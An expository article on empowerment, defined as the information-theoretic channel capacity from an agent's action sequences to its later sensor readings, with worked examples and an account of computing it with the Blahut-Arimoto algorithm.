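# Empowerment: the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its future sensor states

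## What is empowerment meant to capture, and what information theory does it need?

Empowerment measures, in bits, how much an agent could influence what it will later perceive. An agent is anything that senses and acts in a loop with its surroundings, such as an animal, a robot or a simulated point on a grid. Its empowerment is zero if all its actions lead to the same perception, and rises with the number of perceptibly different futures it can reliably bring about. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, of the University of Hertfordshire, proposed the measure in two 2005 conference papers, *Empowerment* and *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. It uses the mathematics of Claude Shannon's theory of communication. The agent's actions are the message, the world is a noisy channel, the agent's sensors are the receiver, and empowerment is the channel's capacity, the most information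 it could carry.

### A utility function for any agent

A utility function scores situations so that an agent can prefer one to another. Engineers usually write one by hand for a particular system and task, and have to write another when either changes. Klyubin and colleagues wondered how nature avoids this problem. Part of the answer is homeostasis. An organism holds certain variables, such as its temperature or sugar level, near a set value, and any drift immediately signals which way to act. But these variables differ between phyla, and evolution had to find them each time.

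Selection also gives sparse feedback. A single wrong action can kill an animal, which then can't learn from it, and populations are small compared with the number of behaviours they would have to try. The central hypothesis of the 2005 papers was that a utility function, the same for all species, guides individuals within their own lifetimes. It would help them survive, and it would speed up evolution by smoothing the fitness landscape (the map from possible organisms to their reproductive success). The papers offer this hypothesis as motivation and don't test it on any living animal. In a 2013 survey chapter also titled *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani still considered the evidence for the biological hypotheses inconclusive.

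The function had to be local, universal and task-independent, and the survey defines each term. "Local" means that the agent needs to know only the dynamics around it, ideally from information it can gather itself. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) also applies the word to time, because the score covers only a limited number of future steps, which gives the agent quick feedback. "Universal" means that one formula fits every pairing of agent and world that probabilities can describe, so an agent's scores before and after it grows a new limb can be compared. "Task-independent" means that the formula includes no goal or external reward. Salge and colleagues allow for "minor niche-dependent parameters", and somebody still has to decide what counts as an action, what counts as a perception and how far ahead to look.

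The search for such a function started from quantities that creatures already pursue, such as the sugar concentration around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group, or the money in a person's bank account. None of these is universal, but each gives its holder more options. More sugar means a longer life and more places to reach, higher rank means a wider choice of mates, and more money means more things one could do. The board game Othello provides a clearer example. Its players made a breakthrough in strategy when they discovered mobility, the number of moves open to a player, and learned to seek more of it when other things were equal. Salge and colleagues add the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in sight, and they reach that preference without working through possible lives with and without it.

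The slogan for empowerment is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." The opening condition matters because an agent with a definite goal may have to give up options to reach it. Salge and colleagues state that an agent which only maximises empowerment will not seek out a goal state that happens to have low empowerment.

### Why counting actions is not enough

A good measure of an agent's options should credit a variety of outcomes only as far as the agent's choice accounts for it. Counting the available actions, as mobility does, is not enough, because many actions may have the same result. In the example that Klyubin and colleagues give, an agent that has a hundred actions but always perceives the same thing afterwards has no control, whereas an agent that can reliably force the world into two states it can tell apart has two futures to choose from. One action may also have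 several results, and counting results instead of actions does not solve that problem. If an agent's only action is to roll a die, six results are possible, but the agent has no control over which one occurs.

Empowerment also needs a rule for when two actions have different results. Turning a page with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if we look only at which page is open at the end, but a different one if we include what the reader sees and feels on the way. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives that effect, directly or indirectly, will never know of having this power. Klyubin and colleagues settle both cases by counting only the effects that show up in the agent's own sensors, even if an onlooker can see others.

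The rule goes back to the psychologist James Gibson, who argued that animals do not ordinarily see the world as geometrical space but know places by what they can perceive and do there. Gibson would have objected to describing this with information theory, since he held that Shannon's measure could not apply to perception because the world does not speak to the observer, so nobody is sending anything. The reply in the empowerment literature is that earlier work, by the cyberneticist Ross Ashby among others, had applied information theory to perception and action without assuming that anyone intends to communicate. This is enough for the calculation, because the formulas need only probabilities. Empowerment also weakens the objection because the agent itself is the sender, and the message is whatever it chooses to do.

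### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

In a simple example, an agent chooses to step left or right, but one time in ten it slips and lands on the other side. Its sensor then reports which side it is on. The following table shows the agent's channel, which is the probability of each sensor reading S given each action A.

| Action A | S = left | S = right |
|---|---|---|
| left | 0.9 | 0.1 |
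| right | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Communication engineers call this the binary symmetric channel. MacKay's *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms* uses the same table to describe a disk drive that flips a tenth of its bits.

Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable before one has looked at it:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), summed over all values s.

Two equally likely values give 1 bit of entropy, four give 2 bits, and a value that is certain gives 0. For two values with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.469 bits. The entropy of a two-way split is usually written H(x), where x is the probability of one of the two values, so H(0.1) = 0.469.

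Conditional entropy, H(S|A), is the uncertainty about the sensor that remains, on average, once one knows the action. Here it is 0.469 bits whichever way the agent goes, because a known choice still leaves a ten per cent chance of a slip. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A).

Mutual information is the average number of bits that the action reveals about the sensor reading. The die-rolling agent shows why H(S|A) is subtracted from H(S). Its H(S) is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits, but knowing the action removes none of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. An agent with a hundred equivalent actions and one unvarying perception also has zero mutual information, because its H(S) is zero.

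Mutual information depends on the channel and also on how often the agent chooses each action, as Roweis (2006), in *Lecture 14*, a set of course notes on information theory, points out. The channel capacity C removes the second dependence by taking the best case:

C = max I(A;S), over all probability distributions p(a) on the actions.

If the slipping agent goes left with probability p, it ends up on the left with probability 0.1 + 0.8p, and the mutual information is H(0.1 + 0.8p) − 0.469. Some values:

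| Probability of choosing left | Probability of ending on the left | H(S), bits | I(A;S), bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.827 | 0.358 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.469 | 0 |

The maximum occurs when the inputs are equally likely, so the capacity is 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits. LNTwww's *Exercise 3.10Z* gives the same value for this channel.

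The bottom row matters most for empowerment. An agent that always goes left has a mutual information of zero, because all the variation in its sensor reading comes from slipping. Its channel still has a capacity of 0.531 bits, since capacity depends on the table of probabilities and not on which actions the agent tends to choose. Klyubin and colleagues define empowerment as a capacity because they want to measure the agent's potential to change the world, which generally differs from the change it actually makes.

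The capacity is 0.531 bits rather than 0.9, even though the agent lands where it meant to nine times in ten, because the outcome alone doesn't show which moves went wrong. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and garbles one in a hundred. The line transmits 919 bits a second, which is 1,000 minus the receiver's remaining uncertainty about what the sender sent, 81 bits a second. Subtracting the errors instead would give 990, which is too high because the receiver does not know which symbols are wrong. If the noise were so heavy that the output had nothing to do with the input, half the symbols would still come out right by chance. Subtracting errors would then give 500 bits a second, although the receiver could do as well by flipping a coin.

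In Shannon's theory, a capacity of a fraction of a bit per step describes what a channel can carry over many steps. With suitable coding, a sender can make errors as rare as it likes at any rate below capacity, but not at rates above it. Over a thousand steps, for example, the slipping agent could send a message of 400 binary digits through its positions with very little risk of error. To get closer to 531 digits per thousand steps at the same low risk, it would need a longer run.

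Changing the numbers in the table brings out a few properties that are easy to get wrong.

- If the agent slips half the time, the capacity is 0. If it slips every time, the capacity is back at 1 bit, because LNTwww rightly treats such a channel as a mere renaming. An agent that always lands on the side opposite to its choice can still determine where it lands. Capacity registers how well the results tell the choices apart, and it is indifferent to which result goes with which choice.
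- Equal odds are best only because the two actions are equally unreliable. With error rates of 1% for one input and 20% for the other, LNTwww finds the maximum, 0.578 bits, when the sender uses the more reliable input 55% of the time.
- Redundant actions drop out by degrees. Shannon works through a channel with three inputs, of which the first always arrives intact and the other two may turn into each other. With no noise the capacity is log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. When the second and third are impossible to tell apart, it is 1 bit, exactly as if they were a single input. If they get swapped a tenth of the time, his formula gives about 1.29.

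Counting actions could not provide the last of these. Three actions may amount to three options, two, or something in between, depending on how well the agent can tell their results apart.

### The perception-action loop

The slipping agent acts once and looks once. Real agents go on acting, and what they do depends on what they have just sensed, so the channel has to be cut out of a loop. Klyubin and colleagues describe the loop with three random variables. S is the sensor. A is the actuator, the variable that holds the agent's action. R is the rest of the system, which takes in the environment and also the agent's own body. A single S and a single A are no restriction, since each can stand for the combined state of many sensors or many actuators. The authors then unroll the loop in time, which means giving each variable one copy per time step, and they fix what depends on what:

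- the sensor reading S(t) depends on R(t);
- the action A(t) depends on S(t);
- the next state of the rest, R(t+1), depends on R(t) and A(t).

The same pattern repeats at every step. The result is a causal Bayesian network, a diagram in which each arrow runs from a cause to its direct effect. Salge and colleagues also draw a version with a variable M for the agent's memory, so that an action can depend on older readings too.

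The arrows mean that an action can affect a later sensor reading only through R: A(t) affects R(t+1), which affects S(t+1). R(t+1) also depends on R(t), so the same action may have different effects in different places. For example, when the agent is next to a wall, a step towards it does nothing. The table of probabilities, and therefore the capacity, can change from one state of the world to another.

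Because of the arrow from sensor to action, the mutual information between an action and a later sensor reading can be high even when the action has no effect on the reading. For example, if an agent opens an umbrella whenever it sees dark clouds and senses rain a little later, its action predicts the rain, but the clouds cause both. Mutual information is symmetric and does not distinguish this case from one in which the action produces the reading. Klyubin and colleagues remove the arrow by assuming an agent with "free will", whose actions do not depend on the state of the system, and consider only how those actions affect the sensor. In practice, one sets the actions independently, for instance at random, and records the later sensor reading. The 2008 paper compares this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that is left, which is the agent's body in its world.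 For an agent that takes three actions, the channel's inputs are then A(t), A(t+1) and A(t+2), each of which feeds into R at the following step, and its output is the sensor reading S(t+3).

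## How exactly is empowerment defined?

For a horizon of n steps, empowerment is the capacity of the channel from a sequence of n actions, A(t), ..., A(t+n−1), to the sensor reading S(t+n) immediately after the last action. The capacity formula is standard, but the table of probabilities it uses needs more care, because watching an agent behave normally will generally produce the wrong table.

### From the perception-action loop to a channel

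A causal Bayesian network breaks the probability of a course of events into factors, one for each variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's direct causes. For a single step of the loop, with r, s and a for the present and r′ and s′ for the next moment, the product is

p(r) · p(s|r) · p(a|s) · p(r′|r, a) · p(s′|r′).

Only p(a|s) describes how the agent behaves. The other factors describe its body, its sensor and its world. To cut the arrow into the action, one deletes p(a|s) and sets the action by hand. Summing over the hidden states then gives the probability of the next reading:

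p(s′|do(a)) = Σ p(r) p(r′|r, a) p(s′|r′), summed over r and r′.

The notation do(a) comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality. It means that someone sets the action to a, rather than observing that it was a.

For n actions, the factor for the world repeats n times:

p(s(t+n)|do(a(t), ..., a(t+n−1))) = Σ p(r(t)) · p(r(t+1)|r(t), a(t)) ⋯ p(r(t+n)|r(t+n−1), a(t+n−1)) · p(s(t+n)|r(t+n)),

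summed over all values of r(t) to r(t+n). The readings in between have dropped out, since no action depends on them any more. The result is a table with one row for each action sequence and one column for each possible final reading. An agent with five actions and a horizon of three has 125 rows. The term p(r(t)) spreads the starting point over several states of the world, and if one knows the starting state, only one of its values remains.

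In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin and colleagues add a variable Z(t) to the cut network. Z(t) is a source of randomness that nothing else in the system influences, and it picks all n actions together. Any later correlation between Z(t) and the sensor must therefore come through the actions. In *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, Ay and Polani (2006) compare this kind of method to pouring dye into a river and looking for it downstream, which works because the river contains no dye of its own.

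The time steps here are numbered as in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a convention still used in, for instance, *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026). Other papers number them differently. Salge and colleagues start the actions at A(t+1) and read the sensor at t+n+1, while *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) pairs the actions A(1) to A(n) with an observation O(n), so the last action and the observation it produces have the same number. In each case, one sensor reading follows n actions, so the quantity is the same.

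### Why the table must come from intervention

A guard at a railway crossing can be in the same position as the agent that opens its umbrella under dark clouds. A bell rings when a train is coming, which happens half the time, and the guard lowers a flag whenever it rings. A minute later the guard sees a train or an empty track. The flag has no effect on the trains. Someone who recorded what the guard does and then sees would get the left half of this table, and someone who also tossed a coin to decide when the guard lowers the flag would get the right half.

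| Flag | Train, from observation | No train, from observation | Train, from intervention | No train, from intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lowered | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| raised | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The left half is a perfect channel with a capacity of 1 bit. The right half has a capacity of 0, which is correct because the flag does nothing. The approaching train causes both the action and the later reading. Replacing p(r) with p(r|a) in the formula for p(s′|do(a)) gives the observed table, because a lowered flag is evidence that a train is coming even though it does not cause one to come. The problem gets worse with longer sequences, because each later action is also evidence about what the agent has sensed during the sequence.

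Ay and Polani give a three-variable version of the same case, in which X and Y both copy a fair coin flip W. The mutual information between X and Y is 1 bit, but the information flow from X to Y, their causal version of mutual information, is 0. They compute information flow as the mutual information over the interventional table, with each input weighted by how often it occurs in the undisturbed system. Empowerment uses the same table but with the weights that maximize the mutual information.

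Recording more data would not always help. In another of their examples, X and Y each hold 0 or 1, always differ, and swap values at every step. The records are the same whether each variable copies the other or flips its own value and ignores the other. Setting Y by hand changes the next X only if X copies Y, so the flow from Y to X is 1 bit if the variables copy each other and 0 if they flip their own values. Transfer entropy, a popular measure of influence between time series, uses only observed probabilities and is 0 in both cases. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) cites the copying case in calling transfer entropy an unsatisfactory measure of causal strength.

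In the two 2005 papers, Klyubin and colleagues attribute the causal character of empowerment to channel capacity itself. They call mutual information "acausal" because it is symmetric, and capacity causal because it "requires complete control" over the input. That is right if the control is real. But one can apply the capacity formula to any table of conditional probabilities, and the guard's observed table gives a full bit. Maximising alone does not remove the common cause, so the later papers were right to make the intervention explicit.

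An intervention also fills in the rows for actions the agent never takes. If the guard never lowers the flag on a quiet day, no record shows what would happen if the guard did, but the interventional probability is still defined. A measure of what an agent could do needs these probabilities for every action.

One can also compute the table from a model of the world instead of trying out random actions. Klyubin and colleagues say that Pearl's methods sometimes recover it from observation alone, for example when one can see the complete state of the system at successive steps, as in a simulation. The guard would then see that whether a train comes depends on where the trains were a minute earlier, whatever the flag does.

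### The maximum over distributions of sequences

With the table in hand, the definition is

𝔈 = max I(A(t), ..., A(t+n−1); S(t+n)), over all distributions p(aⁿ),

where aⁿ stands for a whole sequence of n actions. Written out, the mutual information is

Σ p(aⁿ) p(s|aⁿ) log₂ [p(s|aⁿ) / q(s)], with q(s) = Σ p(aⁿ) p(s|aⁿ),

where p(s|aⁿ) is the interventional probability from the table and q(s) is the overall probability of the reading s. A largest value always exists when there are finitely many actions and readings, since the mutual information changes continuously with the distribution, and the set of distributions is closed and bounded.

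For example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and senses which cell it is in. At each step it can go left, go right or stay, and nothing ever goes wrong. With a horizon of two it has nine sequences:

| Final cell | Sequences that end there |
|---|---|
| 1 | left-left |
| 2 | left-stay, stay-left |
| 3 | stay-stay, left-right, right-left |
| 4 | right-stay, stay-right |
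| 5 | right-right |

Since there is no noise, H(S|A) is 0 and the mutual information is just the entropy of the final cell. If the agent picks all nine sequences equally often, it finishes in the middle more often than at the ends, and the mutual information is 2.20 bits. The mutual information is highest when the agent chooses sequences so that all five cells are equally likely, which gives log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. This is the agent's two-step empowerment in cell 3, measured over the whole sequence rather than per action.

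The maximum runs over joint distributions of the actions, so the second action may depend on the first. This matters in the corridor. Suppose the agent chose its two actions independently and still reached each end a fifth of the time. If it goes right with probability x and left with probability y on the first step, and with probabilities u and v on the second, then xu and yv must both be 1/5. The probability of going out and coming straight back is xv + yu, which is at least 2√(xv · yu) = 2/5. The agent would then end in the middle cell at least twice as often as the 1/5 needed for 2.32 bits. Independent choices therefore can't reach 2.32 bits, which is why a single source Z(t) picks all the actions.

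Because the actions in a sequence are chosen jointly, they can be correlated, so the mutual information between a single action and the final sensor reading may not be that action's contribution. *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality* (Ay, 2020) considers an output that copies one input, Y, and ignores another, X. If X and Y always agree, X has a full bit of mutual information with the output, although it has no influence on it. The total for the two inputs, 1 bit, is still correct, as is the empowerment of a whole action sequence.

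### Bounds and other properties

Most of the basic properties take only a few lines to prove. It helps to write the mutual information as an average over sequences, Σ p(aⁿ) D(aⁿ), where D(aⁿ) is the relative entropy between one row of the table and the average row q:

D(aⁿ) = Σ p(s|aⁿ) log₂ [p(s|aⁿ) / q(s)].

Relative entropy measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is 0 only if the two are identical.

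Empowerment is zero exactly when all action sequences give the same distribution of sensor readings. If all the rows are the same, each equals q, so every D(aⁿ) is 0 for any distribution over sequences. Conversely, if the maximum is 0, then the mutual information is 0 for the uniform distribution over sequences. Since that distribution gives every sequence positive weight, each D(aⁿ) must be 0, so every row equals q.

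Empowerment is also at most the smaller of log₂(number of action sequences) and log₂(number of sensor states). If A is the whole action sequence and S is the sensor state, their mutual information equals both H(S) − H(S|A) and H(A) − H(A|S), so it is at most H(S) and at most H(A). Each of these entropies is at most the logarithm of the number of possible values. With k actions and a horizon of n steps there are kⁿ sequences, so the limit from the actions is n log₂ k, which grows linearly with the horizon, while the limit from the sensor stays the same. For example, an agent with two actions and a horizon of ten has 1,024 sequences, which would allow up to 10 bits, but if its sensor has only eight possible readings, its empowerment is at most 3 bits.

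Coarsening the sensor cannot raise empowerment. Let S′ be a version of S that merges some readings, or adds noise to them, without any further help from the actions. One can split the information that S and S′ together hold about the actions in two ways:

I(A; S, S′) = I(A; S) + I(A; S′|S) = I(A; S′) + I(A; S|S′).

The term I(A; S′|S) is 0, because once S is known, S′ gives no further information about the actions. The term I(A; S|S′) is not negative. So I(A; S′) is at most I(A; S) for every distribution over sequences, and the maximum of I(A; S′) is at most the maximum of I(A; S). If the agent in the corridor could tell only whether it was left of the middle, in the middle or right of it, its empowerment would fall from 2.32 bits to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. According to a lemma in *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026), for a sensor to preserve empowerment in a world without noise, it must distinguish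 all the final states that some capacity-achieving distribution uses. Blurring cells that the agent can't reach within the horizon doesn't reduce empowerment.

Adding actions cannot lower empowerment, provided the old action sequences keep their old effects. Any distribution over the old sequences is also a distribution over the larger set, with probability 0 on the new sequences, so the maximum over the larger set is at least as large. The assumption might fail for a real body. For example, a heavy new arm adds actions but may also make every step shorter.

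The gain can be zero even if the new action looks different from all the others. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a "hop" that moves it left or right at random with equal odds. Any row of the table with a hop in it is a mixture of rows without one. Moving the mixed row's weight to the rows it mixes, in the same proportions, leaves q, and so H(S), unchanged. It can't raise H(S|A), because the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts. The mutual information is therefore no lower without the hop, so randomizing between moves the agent could already choose adds nothing to its empowerment.

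More than one distribution over action sequences may achieve the maximum that defines empowerment, but they all give the same distribution q of the final sensor reading. If two of them gave different output distributions, an equal mixture of the two would have a higher H(S) than their average, because H(S) is strictly concave in q. Its H(S|A) would be exactly their average, because H(S|A) is the average of the entropies of the channel's rows, weighted by the probabilities of the sequences. The mixture would then have higher mutual information than either distribution, which is impossible because both already achieve the maximum.

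Lecture notes from MIT on information theory give this result and add that every input distribution that produces the optimal output distribution also reaches capacity. The added claim doesn't hold for every channel. Suppose an agent has three actions, "left", "right" and a coin flip between the two results. Choosing left and right equally often gives a 50–50 output and 1 bit of mutual information, while always choosing the coin flip gives the same output but 0 bits.

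### Sequences with the same effect

In the corridor, left-stay and stay-left both end in cell 2. The agent can split that cell's weight between them in any way, so the capacity-achieving distribution is not unique. In general, sequences with identical rows count as one, because q and H(S|A) depend only on their total weight. The corridor's nine sequences therefore count as five.

Klyubin and colleagues describe the groups as equivalence classes, and suggest that an agent with many sequences but only two distinct outcomes can be regarded as having two "meta-actions". In their other 2005 paper, they describe a physical level, which lists the movements the body can make, and a logical level above it, which keeps only the differences that reach the sensor. The grouping can vary from place to place. In a completely dark room, looking left or right makes no difference to what one sees, so the two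 movements belong to the same group until someone turns on the light. Other factors, such as the energy each movement uses, could also distinguish them, but empowerment does not include such factors.

### What can take the place of the final reading

The standard definition uses only the sensor reading at t+n, so an effect that appears in the sensor at t+1 and has vanished by t+n doesn't count. Klyubin and colleagues chose this version for simplicity, but they allow the channel's output to be any function of variables downstream of the first action. For example, it could be the whole series of readings S(t+1), ..., S(t+n), or it could include the agent's memory.

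Counting every sensor reading instead of only the last can raise empowerment considerably. If the agent in the corridor counts both of its readings, left-stay and stay-left no longer have the same effect, because they put the agent in different cells after the first step. All nine action sequences then produce different readings, and empowerment rises from 2.32 bits to log₂ 9, or 3.17. Including the earlier readings can never lower empowerment, because the full series contains the final reading.

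If the sensor state includes memory, an agent that remembers its actions can distinguish all its action sequences, so the formula gives it the full n log₂ k everywhere, even locked in a cell where its actions have no effect. *Keep Your Options Open* also mentions an interleaved version, in which the readings begin before the last action. Salge and colleagues regard its interpretation as unsettled, because the output then partly reflects how rich the action sequences are. Taking a single reading after the last action avoids this problem as long as the sensor doesn't record the actions themselves.

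### The maximising distribution is not a policy

The 2005 papers describe the capacity-achieving distribution as the one the agent "should follow" to inject the most information into its sensors. Salge and colleagues distinguish this from what an agent that seeks empowerment does. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, call this distribution "a device for scoring the state".

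In the corridor, two-step empowerment is 1.58 bits in the end cells, 2 bits in cells 2 and 4, and 2.32 bits in the middle. An agent that starts in the middle and wants high empowerment would stay there, even though the action distribution that achieves 2.32 bits would take it to an end cell two times in five.

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) gives separate names to two quantities that it says researchers sometimes conflate. Potential empowerment is the capacity, and effective empowerment is the mutual information that a particular way of behaving achieves. In the paper's example, a hiker at the summit of a mountain could take any of several trails down, so potential empowerment is high, but effective empowerment requires actually taking different trails on different occasions. The agent that stays in the middle of the corridor has a potential empowerment of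 2.32 bits and an effective empowerment of zero.

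## How is it computed when actions and sensor states are finite?

Given the table of probabilities p(s|aⁿ), computing empowerment means finding the distribution over action sequences that maximizes the mutual information between the sequence and the resulting sensor state. In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct sensor states the sequences can reach, so no search is needed. In a noisy world, the search takes an iterative algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut discovered independently in 1972.

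### Without noise, count the reachable readings

If each action sequence leads to exactly one sensor reading, every row of the table has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. H(S|A) is then 0, as in the five-cell corridor, so the mutual information equals H(S).

Let N be the number of different readings that at least one sequence produces. H(S) is at most log₂ N, and it reaches that value when all N readings are equally likely. The agent can always make them equally likely by picking one sequence for each reading, giving each of these a probability of 1/N and ignoring the rest. So

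𝔈 = log₂ N.

Salge and colleagues give the same formula, but they count the readings for which some action has p(s|a) ≥ 0. The sign should be >, because every reading meets the printed condition, even if no action can produce it.

To find N without listing every action sequence, one starts with a set that contains only the current state of the world. At each of the n steps, one applies every action to every state in the set and keeps the distinct results as the new set. N is the number of different sensor readings that the final states give. In a corridor too long for its ends to matter, an agent that can go left, go right or stay has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences at a horizon of ten, but the set never holds more than 21 cells, and the empowerment is log₂ 21, or 4.39 bits. The set has to hold states of the world rather than sensor readings, because two states can give the same reading and still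 lead to different places.

The formula also needs a known starting state. If the agent could be in either of two cells, one sequence may give two readings, and its row then has two nonzero entries instead of a single 1. With noise, log₂ N is only an upper limit, and the slipping agent and the die-rolling agent both have empowerment below it.

### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

With noise, the best distribution must spread outcomes widely while favouring the sequences whose outcomes are reliable. Yeung (2012), in *The Blahut-Arimoto Algorithms*, notes that capacity has a closed formula only in very special cases, so in general one must approximate it numerically. Arimoto (1972), in *An algorithm for computing the capacity of arbitrary discrete memoryless channels*, published a method in January, and Blahut (1972), in *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions*, published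 the same one in July. Blahut describes it as a mapping from one set of input probabilities to another. Repeating it brings the probabilities ever closer to a set that achieves capacity. Klyubin and colleagues pointed to Blahut's algorithm when they introduced empowerment.

For m action sequences, it works as follows:

1. Start with a distribution p(aⁿ) that gives every sequence a positive probability, such as 1/m each.
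2. Compute the average outcome, q(s) = Σ p(aⁿ) p(s|aⁿ), summed over all sequences.
3. For each sequence, compute the divergence of its own outcomes from the average, D(aⁿ) = Σ p(s|aⁿ) log₂ [p(s|aⁿ) / q(s)], summed over all readings.
4. Multiply each p(aⁿ) by 2 to the power D(aⁿ).
5. Divide the results by their sum, Z, so that they add up to 1 again.
6. Return to step 2 with the new distribution.

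The estimate of empowerment in any round is the mutual information for the current distribution, Σ p(aⁿ) D(aⁿ).

The probability of a sequence rises if its outcomes differ strongly from the average, and falls otherwise. As a sequence becomes more probable, the average moves towards its outcomes, which limits further increases. *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis, 2024) states that, at the maximum, every sequence with positive probability has a divergence equal to the capacity, and every sequence with probability 0 has a divergence no greater than the capacity. Any distribution that meets this condition achieves capacity.

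Yeung's proof that the method reaches the maximum brings in a second unknown, g(aⁿ|s), which is a guess at the sequence the agent chose, made from the final reading. The quantity to maximise is

f(p, g) = Σ p(aⁿ) p(s|aⁿ) log₂ [g(aⁿ|s) / p(aⁿ)], summed over all sequences and readings.

For a fixed p, the best guess follows Bayes' rule, g(aⁿ|s) = p(aⁿ) p(s|aⁿ) / q(s), which makes f equal to the mutual information. For a fixed g, the best p(aⁿ) is proportional to 2 to the power Σ p(s|aⁿ) log₂ g(aⁿ|s). Substituting Bayes' rule gives p(aⁿ) times 2 to the power D(aⁿ), which is step 4. Each round therefore maximises f once over p and once over g, and neither step can lower f. Yeung shows that f is concave in p and g together, so the algorithm cannot get stuck where changing p or g alone would not raise f but changing both would.

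### An example with a coin flip

Suppose an agent has three actions and a horizon of one step. Action 1 always gives the sensor reading X, action 2 always gives Y, and action 3 gives X or Y with equal probability.

The calculation starts by giving each action a probability of 1/3, which makes X and Y equally likely on average. Action 1 gives X with probability 1 against an average of 1/2, so its divergence is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Action 2 also has a divergence of 1 bit. Action 3 gives X and Y with their average probabilities, so its divergence is 0. The estimate is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3 of a bit.

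Step 4 doubles the weights of actions 1 and 2 to 2/3 and leaves action 3 at 1/3. The sum Z is 5/3, so the new probabilities are 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. X and Y are still equally likely, the divergences are still 1, 1 and 0, and the next rounds go the same way:

| Rounds completed | Actions 1 and 2, each | Action 3 | Estimate, bits | Largest divergence, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
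| 1 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4/9 | 1/9 | 8/9 | 1 |
| 3 | 8/17 | 1/17 | 16/17 | 1 |

After k rounds the coin-flip action has a probability of 1/(2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1), which tends to 0, and the estimate tends to 1 bit. An agent with only actions 1 and 2 also has 1 bit of empowerment, so the random outcome of action 3 adds none, just as the random hop added none in the corridor.

An action with a random outcome can still be useful if it makes a new reading possible. An agent that has only action 1 always perceives X, so its empowerment is 0. If it gains the coin flip, its empowerment rises to log₂ 5/4, or 0.322 bits, because only the coin flip can produce Y. It reaches this maximum by choosing the coin flip with probability 2/5. An action that always gave Y would have raised its empowerment to 1 bit.

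Every starting probability must be above 0, because each update multiplies the probability by a factor, and 0 times any factor is 0. In the same example, if action 2 starts at 0, the algorithm computes the empowerment of an agent without action 2 and settles at 0.322 bits, although the agent's empowerment is 1 bit.

An implementation should also use the same base for the logarithm and the exponential. Salge and colleagues measure divergence in bits but write step 4 with exp, which uses base e. In the example, that would make the second estimate 0.845 instead of 0.8. The limit would be the same, because the maximum doesn't depend on the size of the steps, but larger steps lack the general guarantee that the estimate never falls. Yu (2009), in *Squeezing the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm for faster convergence*, proves that one may enlarge the exponent without losing this guarantee if the rows of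 the table overlap enough. The overlap is the sum, over all readings, of the smallest probability that any row gives that reading. Using powers of e with bits multiplies the exponent by 1.44, which Yu's theorem allows only if the overlap is at least 0.31. The overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 for the slipping agent and 0 in the coin-flip example, so the theorem covers neither.

### When to stop

The estimates get closer to the capacity but usually never reach it, so a program needs to bound the error. It can do this with two quantities it has already computed. The current estimate is a lower bound on the capacity, because it is the mutual information for one distribution and the capacity is the maximum over all distributions. The largest divergence of any sequence is an upper bound.

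To see why, let p* be a capacity-achieving distribution, q* its distribution of readings and C the capacity. If one weights the current divergences by p*, they come to

Σ p*(aⁿ) D(aⁿ) = C + D(q*‖q),

where D(q*‖q) is the relative entropy between q* and the current average q. This identity is part of the convergence proof in Fasoulakis and colleagues. Relative entropy is never negative, so C is at most the weighted average on the left, and an average can't exceed its largest term. A program can therefore stop when the largest divergence minus the current estimate is below its tolerance. Yu describes this as the usual criterion and traces it to the 1972 work. In the coin-flip example the upper bound is exactly 1 from the start, and the gap falls below 0.01 bits after six rounds. If action 2 wrongly starts at 0, its divergence from the average is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits, when the estimate settles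 at 0.322, so the gap exposes the mistake as long as the program checks every action.

In *Improved Capacity Upper Bounds for the Deletion Channel*, Pinto and Ribeiro (2026) use a closely related test. They divide each sequence's new probability by its old one and stop when the logarithm of the largest ratio is below the tolerance. That logarithm equals the largest divergence minus log₂ Z. The term log₂ Z is also a lower bound on the capacity, and it lies between the old estimate and the new one. In the first round of the example, log₂ Z is log₂(5/3), or 0.737, and the two estimates are 0.667 and 0.8.

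Salge and colleagues suggest two simpler rules, running a fixed number of rounds or stopping when the estimate hardly changes, but neither gives a bound on the error. Suppose action 3 gave X 99% of the time and Y otherwise. It would still add nothing, because it is a mixture of actions 1 and 2. But when X and Y are equally likely, its divergence would be about 0.92 bits, which is so close to the capacity of 1 bit that its probability would fall by only about 5% a round. A program that stopped when the estimate changed by less than 0.0001 bits would underestimate the capacity by more than 0.0015 bits.

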